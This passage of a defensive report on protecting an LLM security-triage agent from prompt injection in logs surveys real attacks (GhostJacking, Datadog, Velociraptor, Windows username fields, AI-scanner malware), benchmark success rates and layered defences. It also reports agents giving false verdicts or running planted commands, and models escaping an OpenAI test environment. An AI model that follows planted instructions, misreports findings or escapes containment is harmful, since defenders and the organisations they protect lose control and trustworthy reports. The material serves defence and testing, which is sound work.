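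The weakness was in the agent's permissions, since the firewall had worked as its operators intended. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the agent could read Cloudflare's data through one connection and change its settings through another. Without the second connection, the planted text could have produced a misleading report but could not have changed the DNS settings.

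Tenet showed variants of the attack on Datadog and Sentry, two services that collect errors from running software. Attackers could use keys that companies leave visible in their web pages to plant false error reports. A coding agent that read the reports ran the attacker's program. In the Sentry variant, Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, first processed the false report and presented the attacker's proposed fix as its own finding. A second agent then acted on it.

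Tenet reports that the Cloudflare attack succeeded nine times in ten against the coding agent Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. Tenet sells protection for AI agents, and the result comes from one laboratory setup. It shows that the attack can work reliably, but not how often it would succeed against another agent with other instructions.

Claims about the number of exposed companies also need care. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* claims that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. But the percentages it gives, 42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog, count the companies that use each platform, whether or not they have connected an agent with write access. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup and confirmed that six were in the Fortune 500.

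The researchers say the three platforms acknowledge that they cannot close the gap themselves. Tenet advises customers to block agents' outbound network access by default, which would stop an agent from downloading an attacker's program. Blocking access would probably not have prevented the DNS change, because the agent made it through a connection it was supposed to have, and only a limit on that connection would have helped.

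### Hijacked verdicts and hijacked actions

At the Black Hat Asia 2026 security conference, Nakajima, an incident responder at the Japanese IT company NTT DATA, showed how much an agent's permissions matter. Nakajima's study, *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, connected an LLM agent to Velociraptor, a tool investigators use to collect evidence from many computers and run commands on them. The attacker already controlled one Windows computer and planted instructions where an investigation would find them, such as in the list of scheduled tasks.

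In some demonstrations, the planted text made the agent report that it had found no threat. In others, it made the agent identify a legitimate browser update task as malicious and invent reasons for this. In a third group, the agent used Velociraptor's own functions against the network by running the attacker's program with higher privileges, running commands on a connected Linux computer, and sending data out through a function intended for consulting an AI provider.

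These last demonstrations assumed that the agent had administrator access. Velociraptor also has an investigator role, which allows most forensic work but withholds the functions that run commands. Nakajima found that this role prevented the hijacked actions but not the false verdicts. The study showed that hijacked actions are possible, but it measured success rates only for hiding evidence, where they ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model and the analyst's request.

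There is a good argument for dealing with hijacked actions before false verdicts. A false verdict gives intruders more time on a computer they already control, while a hijacked action can give them access to computers they could not otherwise reach. It can also destroy the evidence that would expose a false verdict. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an update agent with broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both.

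False verdicts still matter, because an intruder who can get one alert closed at the invented company may not need to hijack anything else. But the company can rule out some actions completely by withholding a permission, while no permission setting can ensure that a verdict is true. Limiting actions is therefore easier than preventing false verdicts, and it also makes the remaining problem smaller.

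### A case where the limits held

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous security research agent, began probing the build pipelines of public software projects. The security company StepSecurity counted at least seven targeted repositories. In some of them, the attacker ran code and stole credentials with write permissions, according to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026).

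Datadog was one of the targets. Its engineers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking*, published in March, that the attacker proposed a code change with a command hidden in a file name. One of the pipeline's workflows, GitHub's term for automated jobs, put the file name into a script without making it safe first. Datadog's AI security system for reviewing code changes raised an alert 33 seconds after the proposal appeared, but the workflow had already tried and failed to run the command. The attacker tried again 18 minutes later, and this time the command ran within 15 seconds.

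The attacker now had code running under a workflow that could write to the repository, and used it to push a harmless change to a new branch. Datadog's organisation-wide GitHub rules prevented anything worse. They required all changes to the main branch to go through a proposal, barred workflows from creating or approving proposals, and restricted write access to version tags. The workflow also held no critical secrets. Unlike the owner's token at LiteLLM, a credential stolen from this workflow could not have switched the rules off.

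About two hours after the first attempt, the same account submitted two false issue reports to another Datadog repository, with instructions aimed at an LLM that assigns incoming reports to teams. The LLM did not follow them. Hamsen and colleagues do not rely on that result, and cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, and a 40.7% chance against the older Sonnet 4.5. They also checked what a successful injection could have reached, and concluded that the attacker would have obtained no sensitive secrets and could not have put code into the repository.

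This account comes from Datadog, which was the target and sells security products. The attacker also seems to have mainly wanted to leave a mark, so the case can't show how the rules would have held up against someone more persistent. But the timings support setting limits in advance, because the alert came very quickly and was still too late to stop a command from running.

### Building limits around the agent

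The invented company should split its triage agent into two services, each with its own service account. The triage account can then change the status of alerts and nothing else, while the response account can isolate computers but cannot close alerts. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal keys more easily when organisations share them among agents. Separate accounts also make the logs more useful and let triage continue if the company has to disable the response account.

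Security products usually let customers grant read and write permissions separately. Microsoft's Defender, for example, has a distinct permission for isolating a machine. Swimlane's *Microsoft Defender*, a guide to connecting Swimlane's automation software to that product, lists the permissions for reading alerts separately from those for responding to them. It advises customers to "Grant only what your playbooks need", a playbook being a prepared sequence of response steps. The company will need to check which machines each permission covers as well as its name. Microsoft's documentation describes a device-group limit on requests made with a user's credentials, but mentions no such limit for software that acts under its own identity.

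The model that reads the logs should have no tools at all. David C passes on the rule that when an LLM processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. An unknown visitor to the company's website isn't allowed to isolate computers, so a model reading that visitor's request shouldn't be allowed to either. In practice, the model returns a verdict and conventional software determines what happens next.

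This only works if the model's answer is too restricted to contain an instruction. If the reading model writes a free-text summary and a second model with tools acts on it, the summary can include the attacker's instructions, much as Seer passed them to the coding agent. Hamsen and colleagues publish a small workflow that avoids this problem. An LLM may read one file and write to one other, and its answer must be one of three permitted words. Ordinary code rejects anything else. Only the final step, which involves no LLM, receives the credential for changing the repository.

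The triage agent could be allowed to answer only "harmless", "suspicious" or "severe". The LLM should not name the computer to isolate. The software can get the name from the SIEM's record of the alert and grant permission to isolate that machine once. This applies Hardy's idea of a capability, since the alert both identifies the target and authorises the action. A planted instruction to isolate the administrators' machines would then have no effect, because the alert came from the accounts department. An intruder could still try to forge log entries that implicate another computer, so the company needs further checks.

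*Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, workshop paper, February 2026) describes a design for those checks called Agent-Lock. The agent has to submit each proposed action in a fixed format, with the target, the evidence and a plan for undoing it. Conventional code compares the proposal with the company's records and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The code refuses every request to isolate or shut down the most important machines, such as the domain controllers that check logins, and gives any machine missing from the inventory the same protection. It also refuses sequences of actions that would cut off monitoring, and calls a person if the agent attempts more than three medium-risk actions within a minute.

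Addington tested part of this design on 50 synthetic incidents, running each five times. Without a guardrail, the agent took harmful or incorrect actions in 14% of the harmless cases and 22% of the adversarial ones. Checking only the format of its proposals reduced these rates to 10% and 18%. With the policy checks, both rates fell to zero, but the share of real threats handled successfully also fell, from 98% to 94%. The checks wrongly blocked 6% of valid actions and took 54 milliseconds on average.

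These results are encouraging, but they come from a small test that Addington built, and they include no real incidents. They are also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's tests, in which 8 of 10 injections succeeded when Addington switched off the check on where evidence came from. The unprotected agent's 22% would suggest a much lower rate. The paper also includes a proof that the agent cannot disrupt the most important machines, but it assumes that the inventory labels them correctly and that the attacker alters only one log record at each step. Even so, the rule that protects these machines doesn't depend on the LLM's judgement, and a reviewer can read it in a minute.

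The policy code needs to run on a different server from the agent, under an account that the agent cannot use. It also has to check permissions at each request, because a check made only when the agent starts can be out of date by the time it acts. Even when the policy code is separate, a capable agent may get past a boundary without any outsider hijacking it. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued advice after an OpenAI test in which models got out of their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted. OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for that test.

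A workable set of limits for the invented company might look like this.

| Action | Account that can do it | Limit enforced by code | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read alerts and context | Reading account | No write access | Never |
| Close an alert | Triage account | Only the alert just judged | When the alert concerns a protected machine |
| Isolate an ordinary computer | Response account | Only the computer in the alert, five an hour | When requests exceed the cap |
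| Isolate a protected machine | On-call staff only | Refuses all requests from agents | Always |
| Release an isolated computer | Administrators only | Refuses all requests from agents | Always |
| Wipe a computer or delete evidence | Administrators only | Refuses requests without a second person's approval | Always |

The agent has no permission to release computers because a hijacked agent could reconnect an intruder whom analysts had just cut off. The company's list of protected machines should include its domain controllers, the servers that run the SIEM and the endpoint management tool, and the computers administrators would use to repair the damage.

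### What a cap achieves

Suppose an intruder hijacks the agent and gets past the rule that it may isolate only the computer in the alert, at the start of a 12-hour night when nobody is watching. With a cap of five isolations an hour, the agent can isolate 60 of the company's 2,000 computers, or 3%, by morning. Microsoft's service accepts up to 100 isolation requests a minute and 1,500 an hour, so without a cap, an agent using it could send requests for all 2,000 in about 65 minutes.

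Isolating 60 computers would still disrupt work the next morning. The company has about 50 real attacks a month, fewer than two a day, so it could also limit the tool to ten isolations in any 24 hours without affecting normal work. That would reduce the number of computers isolated that night from 60 to 10. The intruder could still choose the available computers whose isolation would do the most harm, so the protected list is as important as the cap in limiting the damage.

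An intruder can also exploit the caps. Someone who triggers five isolations of unimportant laptops uses up the hour's allowance and may then attack a sixth computer undisturbed. The software should therefore send requests above the cap to the on-call analyst instead of discarding them. In a fast-spreading attack, the analyst can raise the cap for a few hours.

Limiting how many alerts the agent can close would help less. A limit would catch an agent that suddenly closed hundreds, but an intruder may need only one alert wrongly closed. The agent closes about 12 an hour on average, so one more would easily stay within the limit.

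Isolation is a good candidate for automation partly because people can undo it. The request that reconnects a machine, described in Microsoft's *Release device from isolation API*, has the same hourly limit, so releasing 2,000 computers would also take over an hour. Microsoft warns that a device behind a full VPN tunnel, which sends all its traffic through the company's network, cannot reach the Defender cloud service once isolated, so a release request might never arrive. The company should test isolating and releasing one computer of each type before it lets an agent isolate computers at night.

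Other actions are only partly reversible. An administrator can restore DNS settings in minutes but can't retrieve the emails that went to the attacker in the meantime. The company should classify an action as reversible only if an administrator can undo its consequences as well as the change itself.

### What approval costs

Having a person approve every action would take analysts many hours, though it seems the safest option and Infosecurity Magazine lists approval of every command among Tenet's recommendations. At the invented company, 1,000 alerts reach the analysts each month. If each alert led to an approval request that took two minutes to check, the analysts would spend about 33 hours a month on approvals. Approving the 9,000 closures as well would take another 300 hours, and the analysts would be doing the triage themselves again.

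An analyst who spends ten seconds on each request can finish all 1,000 in under three hours. Nearly all the requests will be sensible, so the analyst will rarely see this habit cause harm, and the approvals will gradually stop providing any protection. Addington therefore treats an analyst's attention as scarce. Agent-Lock should interrupt people as little as possible without ever breaking a hard safety rule.

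Approval works best for a short list of rare, serious actions. The approver should see a description of the action, its target and any irreversible effects, generated from the request by conventional code. The agent's own explanation can appear below this description but should not replace it, because an attacker who has hijacked the request may also have influenced the explanation. In the GhostJacking demonstration, for example, the agent reported that it had resolved the issue.

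### Slow response and wrong response

Every approval also delays the response to a real attack. Whether the delay is worth it depends on the computer, and a rough calculation can help. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is real, *W* the harm from isolating the computer wrongly, and *D* the harm from waiting if the attack is real. The average harm is (1 − *p*)*W* from acting at once and *pD* from waiting, so acting at once is better when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*).

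Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop loses someone an hour of work, and leaving a real intruder on it until morning leads to 100 hours of cleanup. Isolating the laptop at once then saves time on average if the probability of an attack is above about 1%. At most 50 (5%) of the 1,000 alerts the agent passes on each month are real, and at that rate even an average alert exceeds the threshold. The company would still reserve isolation for severe verdicts, because 950 wrongful isolations a month would exceed its caps and exhaust employees' patience.

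The result is different for a domain controller. If wrongly isolating it stops work on all 2,000 computers for an hour, 2,000 hours of work are lost. Even if waiting would lose 1,000 hours, ten times as many as for the laptop, the agent would need to be right at least two times in three to justify isolating it. An average alert is far less reliable than that, so it makes sense to wake someone up.

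The calculation assumes that *p* has not been manipulated, but an intruder who writes part of the evidence may be able to manipulate it. The calculation can still help the company choose between speed and caution when the concern is ordinary mistakes. Against deliberate deception, the company has to rely on the caps and the protected list, because they apply however convincing the evidence looks.

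Official advice leaves some room for judgement. The joint guidance of May 2026 tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, read strictly, would rule out the company's triage agent. The July advice from the Australian Signals Directorate is more favourable to agents in cyber defence. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses and extending autonomy as assurance improves, while requiring approval for riskier activities and keeping a way to reverse actions where necessary.

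To follow that advice, the company could have analysts approve every isolation for the first three months and record which requests they reject. If they reject few requests for ordinary laptops, it can automate those first, starting at night, because that is when a wrongful isolation interrupts hardly anyone and approval takes longest. But a hijacked agent could also go unnoticed for longest at night, so the cap should be lower then than during the day.

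## Checking what the AI system reads

Caps and protected lists limit what a hijacked triage agent can do, but the agent could still close the one alert that an intruder needs closed. To reduce that risk, the invented company has to control the text that reaches the LLM. Conventional code can handle much of this, for example by rejecting entries that are too long or come from an unknown sensor. But it can't reliably determine whether a sentence in a log is evidence about an attack or an instruction to the model.

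### How attackers get text into logs

Anyone who can reach a Windows computer's login service can write to its security log without an account, because Windows records the username and domain entered in a failed login. *Scenario 3*, published by the security company LevelBlue in January 2026, reports that both fields accepted at least 120 characters, although online documentation gave a limit of 20 for the username. LevelBlue's researcher used the space for instructions to any model that might summarise the log. The resulting summary named a payroll computer as the source of the failed login, gave a false address for it and didn't mention the change. An analyst who trusted the summary would have investigated the wrong machine. An earlier LevelBlue post, *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, warned that attackers can also use planted text to hide attacks or invent events.

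LevelBlue contacted Microsoft about the length of the two fields, and says Microsoft decided that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. The decision is understandable, because Windows had correctly recorded what somebody typed, and the summariser was a model that LevelBlue had set up for the test. A shorter limit would have made the attack harder but would not have fixed the summariser. Organisations that connect an LLM to their logs should expect to deal with this weakness themselves.

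Attackers can also put text into most other sources of security data. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists the web address, browser description, request contents, domain name in a lookup and attempted username among the fields an attacker can write. One request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it. Ordinary error logs are exposed too, because software that fails on unexpected input usually copies that input into the error message, as Shah (2026) notes in *LogJack*.

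An alert also contains more reliable fields, such as the time and user that the sensor supplied in the night-time alert. The LLM cannot distinguish these fields from the attacker's words unless the agent's software labels them.

### What conventional checks can enforce

Validation means checking input against fixed rules before using it. The table shows how the company could apply five kinds of check to the night-time alert.

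| Check | Rule | What it prevents | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | The time must be a valid time and the address a valid internet address | Sentences in fields that should hold numbers | Anything in a free-text field, such as the command |
| Length | The LLM receives at most 500 characters of the command | Long instructions and padding | A short false claim |
| Encoding | Software replaces invisible and look-alike characters with visible codes | Text that the model reads but an analyst cannot see | Instructions in plain text |
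| Source | The SIEM accepts entries only from registered sensors | Reports forged from outside | An attacker's words in a genuine entry |
| Volume | The agent reads a fixed number of entries per alert | A flood that pushes evidence out of the model's input | One well-placed entry |

Software often lacks even basic checks. PointGuard AI reports that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can read its own logs to diagnose faults, recorded parts of failed web connections without shortening or cleaning them. As a result, anyone who could reach the agent over the internet could write to its logs without signing in. Eye Security, which found the flaw, says OpenClaw's maintainers fixed it before publication.

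Checking the source of an entry is only as reliable as the key that identifies the source. SC Media reports that Tenet, in the GhostJacking research, found more than 2,700 Datadog keys exposed in web pages. A company that publishes a key in a web page should treat entries sent with that key as text from strangers, even when the key is valid.

A length limit can remove evidence from a long command. If the software keeps only the first 500 characters, an intruder can fill those with harmless text and put the damaging part after them. The SIEM should therefore store the full command, and the software should mark the cut so that it is visible to both the LLM and the analyst. An unusually long username is suspicious, and conventional code can raise an alert for it without using the LLM.

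The encoding check matters most where people are supposed to catch the model's mistakes. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "perception gap" for content that looks different to a tool, a person and a model. For example, an investigator can't see white text on a white page, but software that extracts the text passes it to the model like any other sentence. A person can also read words in an image that a text-only model can't. An analyst who checks the triage agent's verdict should be able to open the exact text that the LLM received, next to the original.

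Volume checks guard against flooding, a cruder attack than planting instructions for the model. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and some software silently drops whatever doesn't fit, so an intruder who generates thousands of dull entries may keep the model from seeing the important one. When the company's software has to leave entries out, it should send the alert to an analyst instead of letting the agent close it.

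### Why this is harder than SQL injection

All five checks work on the form of the input. Security engineers have fixed a similar problem, SQL injection, and many expect the same kind of fix here. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's name into such a command, a visitor can type a command instead of a name, and the database will run it. The remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare in websites, thanks to better defaults and approaches.

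Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, but LLMs have no equivalent defence against prompt injection. David C therefore considers it dangerous to compare the two attacks, because the comparison encourages teams to look for a complete fix instead of making attacks less likely to succeed and less harmful when they do. David C also advises caution about any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether, and about filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

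Developers can put labels around untrusted text and tell the model that everything inside is data. This helps, but the labels are also only text. Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) describes research which found that models learn to recognise each role's typical writing style, not just the tags that mark the role. A model may therefore treat a sentence that sounds like a SOC administrator as somewhat authoritative, even inside a field labelled as untrusted.

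Some planted text contains false claims rather than instructions. For example, the command in the night-time alert might include a comment that falsely describes the program as the accounts department's approved reporting tool. A filter that looks for instructions would miss this comment. Breitinger and colleagues point out that current defences largely miss such false claims. They also note that a model can treat as an instruction what a person would read as a claim, and that nobody can reliably predict from the text how a model will interpret it.

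One remedy for false claims is to compare them with a record that the attacker couldn't write. Breitinger and colleagues put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a disk image, along with a note made to look like an image classifier's output that identified the animals as triceratops. The forensic tool returned every file as text, so the model could not see the photographs and repeated the false identification. When the researchers gave the model access to the images, it reported that the note contradicted them. This fix worked for only one of the two models they tried, but the principle also applies to the triage agent. Conventional code can look up the program in the company's list of approved software and give the LLM the result, so the LLM doesn't have to rely on the comment in the command.

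### Testing four defences on one model

Pandey and Bhujang measured how well common defences work when an attacker plants text in logs. They generated synthetic logs of attacks such as SQL injection and attempts to log in with stolen passwords. They then planted text in one attacker-written field of each malicious log and gave the logs to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to classify each log, summarise it or recommend a response.

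Pandey and Bhujang tested four kinds of planted text: direct commands to ignore earlier instructions, false claims to be someone in authority, such as a SOC administrator, forged end-of-log markers followed by a fake verdict, and instructions made to look like encoded data. They tested each kind on three tasks at four levels of defence, giving 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious logs and 80 harmless ones.

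At the lowest level, the model's only defence was a short description of its role. The next level put each field inside labels and told the model that the contents were data. The other two levels kept the labels. One added a scrubber that replaced suspicious phrases before the text reached the model, and the other added constrained output, which forced the answer into a fixed form.

Direct commands never got a malicious log classified as benign, and succeeded in at most 15% of cases in any condition. Text that looked encoded always failed. The table shows the success rates of the two kinds that worked best, and the average for all four.

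| Task and planted text | No defence | Labelled fields | Labels and scrubber | Labels and constrained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response advice, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
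| Response advice, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average of all 12 conditions | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

The margin of error on the main results is about seven to nine percentage points, so the difference between 15% and 22% could be chance. The rise from 15% to 33% is harder to attribute to chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that constrained output acts too late, after the model has already read the false claim, and that a model with only a few permitted answers may then be more likely to answer "benign". They did not test this explanation separately. The company should still restrict its agent to three possible verdicts to protect later steps, but it shouldn't expect this to make the verdicts more accurate.

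Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. Forged structure succeeded against 96% of undefended summaries. They left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. One described an obvious SQL injection as routine traffic. None explicitly declared the log harmless, so software that searches summaries for the word "benign" would miss most of these failures. The invented company rated its log summariser only as elevated because it assumed that analysts go back to the logs, and these results are a good reason to check whether they do.

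The averages make the defences look somewhat better than they are, because half of the conditions involve planted text that hardly ever worked. For false authority and forged structure alone, the attacks' average success rate falls from 50.5% with no defence to 23.5% with constrained output and 22.5% with the scrubber. An attacker who has read the study would use the text that works. The study didn't test the scrubber and constrained output together, so it doesn't show how well they would work in combination.

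GPT-4o mini was already old when the study appeared in May 2026, and many organisations would choose a stronger model for security work, so the exact percentages may not apply to them. The study is more useful for showing that a defence can help with one task and do little for another. A company can only find out how well a defence works for its own tasks by testing it on them.

### Why results vary so much

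Other studies report rates from zero to well above 80%. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three production LLMs with LogInject, a collection of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. The attacks were designed to conceal activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the output. Without special defences, they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most. Input filtering, stronger prompts and output checks together reduced the success rate to 8.4%. The researchers also split planted text across several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would process only fragments. These split attacks succeeded 76.4% of the time.

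In Shah's LogJack benchmark, models differed widely in how often they ran commands planted in the data they read. Shah connected eight models to tools for investigating and repairing cloud systems, and planted 32 attack texts in logs and similar records. Shah tested each model on every text five times, for 160 trials per model. Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Sonnet is the smaller of the two Claude models, so a buyer can't assume that a bigger model from the same company will be safer. Telling the models to report their findings without carrying out repairs cut the rate to zero for most of them, but Llama still ran the command in 30% of trials.

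Shah measured which commands the models ran rather than the verdicts they reached, so these percentages can't be compared directly with those of Pandey and Bhujang. A model that refuses to run a planted command might still base its verdict on a false statement in the same log. A model could also resist the planted command and still act unsafely. Sonnet flagged an injection in 72% of trials, but in 19% it ran risky commands other than the planted one. It ran no risky commands on harmless logs, which suggests that the planted text had influenced it.

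Newer models seem to handle simple planted text well. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares verdicts on the same cases with and without planted text. When the text was in half of the fields that an attacker could write, Gemini 4 read it in seven cases and a lighter model read it in 13, and neither closed a case because of it. When the text was in every such field of the attack's own events, the lighter model wrongly closed one case, while Gemini 4 closed none and rated the affected cases as malicious. The numbers are small, and verdicts changed in about 10% of cases even without planted text. The test also used fixed strings, which the paper calls a weak test.

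Research on code scanners suggests that attackers' text is much more effective when it is tailored to the target. Breitinger and colleagues cite a study by Thornton in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models. *ALIBI* (2026), by contrast, tailored comments to the code under review and consistently suppressed correct reports of vulnerabilities. One comment claimed that another part of the program guaranteed a value would always exist. In a detector that simulated a debate between reviewers, the final reviewers accepted this claim and dismissed the security researcher's concern as speculative. The comment read like one a competent programmer would write, so a filter for suspicious phrases would probably have missed it.

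A sponsored SC Media article, *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, describes similar results for defences in general, with human testers getting past all 12 they examined. An attacker may not see the triage agent's verdicts, which makes it harder to adapt an attack. But Breitinger and colleagues observe that a commercial product often ships with the same prompts for every customer, so an attacker who obtains a copy can practise on it unnoticed.

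### Filters that miss attacks inside logs

Cloud providers sell guardrails that scan text for prompt injection before it reaches a model. Shah tested several of them on the 32 attack texts in LogJack. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and an open-source classifier from ProtectAI each detected one, and Google's Model Armor detected none. Amazon's guardrail did not inspect this type of input. All the filters that did inspect it recognised the same texts when Shah presented them on their own. The filters treated an instruction to change permissions as ordinary operational advice when it was surrounded by timestamps, error codes and service names.

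This suggests a simple improvement, though Shah did not test it. The company's software could scan each attacker-written field separately before joining the fields into one text. The filter would then receive a username or browser description without the formatting that disguised Shah's attacks. The software would also need to scan the combined fields of related entries, because Karanjai and colleagues succeeded with fragments that looked harmless individually.

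In a SOC, the filter should change where the alert goes and leave the evidence intact, rather than block what it finds. An email service can discard a suspicious message, but a triage agent that discards a suspicious log entry has hidden it, as the intruder wanted.

### Attempts against real scanners

Malware authors have already tried to influence AI scanners. In June 2025, somebody in the Netherlands uploaded a program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. The program contained a message asking any AI model that analysed the code to forget its instructions and report no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the message failed against OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. Much of the program looked unfinished, and Check Point could only speculate about the author's motives.

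Koi Security found a later attempt in a package on npm, a public store for JavaScript code. The package imitated a popular tool for checking code style and stole passwords and keys from developers' computers. It also contained a line, which the program never used, stating that the code was legitimate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach* reports nearly 17,000 installations. Koi does not know whether the line fooled any scanner, so the installations are not evidence that it worked. An ordinary failure helped the attacker more. A security project had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but npm had not removed it, and warnings did not carry over to new versions.

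By March 2026, an organised group known as TeamPCP was using the technique. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarises a report by Mandiant, a security firm that had responded to the group's attacks. TeamPCP stole credentials for AI services and used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and LLM-based security scanners. The summary gives no success rate, but it does show that capable criminals think the method is worth using in an attack, which the two earlier samples could not.

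### What an 11.8% success rate would mean

Suppose the invented company's agent is as easy to mislead as GPT-4o mini was on average with constrained output. An intruder makes 20 break-in attempts, each containing planted text and raising one alert. Each attempt has an 88.2% chance of failing to mislead the agent, so if the attempts are independent, the probability that the agent wrongly closes at least one alert is 1 − 0.882²⁰, or about 92%.

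The odds are much lower for an intruder who has to stay completely hidden. If a break-in raises five alerts and any one of them would lead analysts to the rest, the intruder stays hidden only if the agent closes all five. The probability of that is 0.118⁵, or about 0.002%.

An intruder would probably reuse text, and text that misleads a model once is likely to mislead it again, so neither number is a forecast. In the extreme case, a given text works every time or never, and both probabilities equal the 11.8% chance that the intruder picked one that works. For the company, this is much better than 92% but about 5,000 times worse than 0.002%. Requiring an intruder to hide several alerts therefore gives much less protection if one model judges all of them.

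The average is also a poor predictor of how often a particular attacker will succeed. In the study, false authority alone succeeded 33% of the time against a classifier with constrained output. If the company wants a number for planning, it should measure the success rate of the most effective text its testers can write, because an average includes ineffective text that attackers would stop using.

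### A procedure for the triage agent

The company can apply these findings in six steps. The first four prepare the input and need repeating whenever someone connects a new data source.

1. **Map the fields that outsiders can write.** Put a harmless, unique word into a failed login, a web request, a file name and every other input an outsider can reach, then search the LLM's input for it. Seymour, in *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 conference, takes a similar approach by cataloguing which attacker-controlled fields survive the journey into a working SIEM and then testing whether text in each can steer an agent. Documentation is not enough for this step, as the Windows username field shows.

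2. **Keep the provenance of every field.** Provenance is a record of where data came from. The software should store "written by the sensor" or "written by an outsider" with each field and show it to both the LLM and the analyst. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the model to cite the fields that support any harmless verdict. The company could choose the field names from a fixed list and have conventional code refuse to close an alert if all the cited fields came from outsiders. A misled model can still cite a reliable field that it hardly considered, so this rule catches only some mistakes.

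3. **Remove free text that the task doesn't need.** To assess the night-time alert, the LLM needs to know which programs ran, but it may not need the document's title or comments. Code can often replace text with a fact, such as "not on the approved software list" or "the command contains 3,000 characters". The company can't remove everything, because the words in a command or web address are often the best evidence of an attack. The SIEM should keep the originals in any case.

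4. **Label the remaining text as data.** Pandey and Bhujang advise escaping it, which means converting characters with a special function, such as those that form tags, into harmless equivalents. An attacker then cannot end a labelled field early by writing the closing tag. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which marking untrusted text reduced successful attacks from over 50% to below 2%, but a fixed marker can be imitated by anyone who knows it. The software should therefore generate a new random marker for each request. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes a log search tool that tells its model to treat log lines only as examples of a format, and calls such measures "defense-in-depth measures, not guarantees".

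5. **Test again whenever the model or prompt changes.** Use pairs of alerts that are identical except for the planted text, so that the difference in verdicts shows its effect. Include false authority and forged structure, test summaries separately from verdicts, and let the tester revise the text after seeing the results. Testing the actual model matters. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier research, and it predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time in undefended classification, where GPT-4o mini never followed them.

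6. **Treat a detected injection as an alert.** An ordinary user has almost no reason to put instructions for an AI system into a username. When a filter or the model finds some, the software should keep the entry, mark the alert as suspicious and prevent the agent from closing it.

A clean test result in step 5 also doesn't rule out a low failure rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none of Shah's planted commands in 160 trials, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 2.3%. A triage agent with a perfect record over the same number of trials could still have a true failure rate of 2.3%, and it would then miss about one attack a month if all 50 attackers used planted text. The company would need many more trials to rule that out, and the result would apply only to the kinds of text it had tested.

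The alerts in step 6 can come from the model as well as from a separate filter. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) describes a triage design in which the LLM must fill in a field for injection attempts with every decision. When Eye Security tested OpenClaw, it detected planted text in its own logs and raised an alert. But detecting an attack doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. In another of Breitinger and colleagues' experiments, a model considered that a planted note might be an attack, then contacted the address in it anyway. Conventional code should therefore act on the model's warning and override any verdict that comes with it.

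Attackers often need several tries to find text that manipulates the model, so their early failures can reveal them. David C recommends logging enough to spot these failed attempts, potentially including the model's full input and output. The company should also look for text meant to make the model refuse to answer, since an intruder may benefit as much from a missing verdict as from a false one.

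False alarms will limit how sensitive the filter can be. If it wrongly flags 1% of the company's 10,000 monthly alerts, analysts will receive up to 100 on top of their usual 1,000. ProtectAI's classifier wrongly flagged one of the ten harmless records in Shah's test. Ten records are far too few to estimate a rate, but if the true rate were 10%, the filter could double the analysts' workload. The company should test any filter on a month of its own past alerts before using it to choose which ones people must read.

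## Checking what the AI system concludes

Input checks make it harder for an intruder's text to mislead the triage agent, but the agent can also misjudge an attack that contains no planted text. The hypothetical company has to find such mistakes among the 9,000 alerts a month that nobody opens. It also needs a rule for alerts that get no verdict from the agent, because attackers have started to prevent verdicts on purpose.

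### Verdicts and null results

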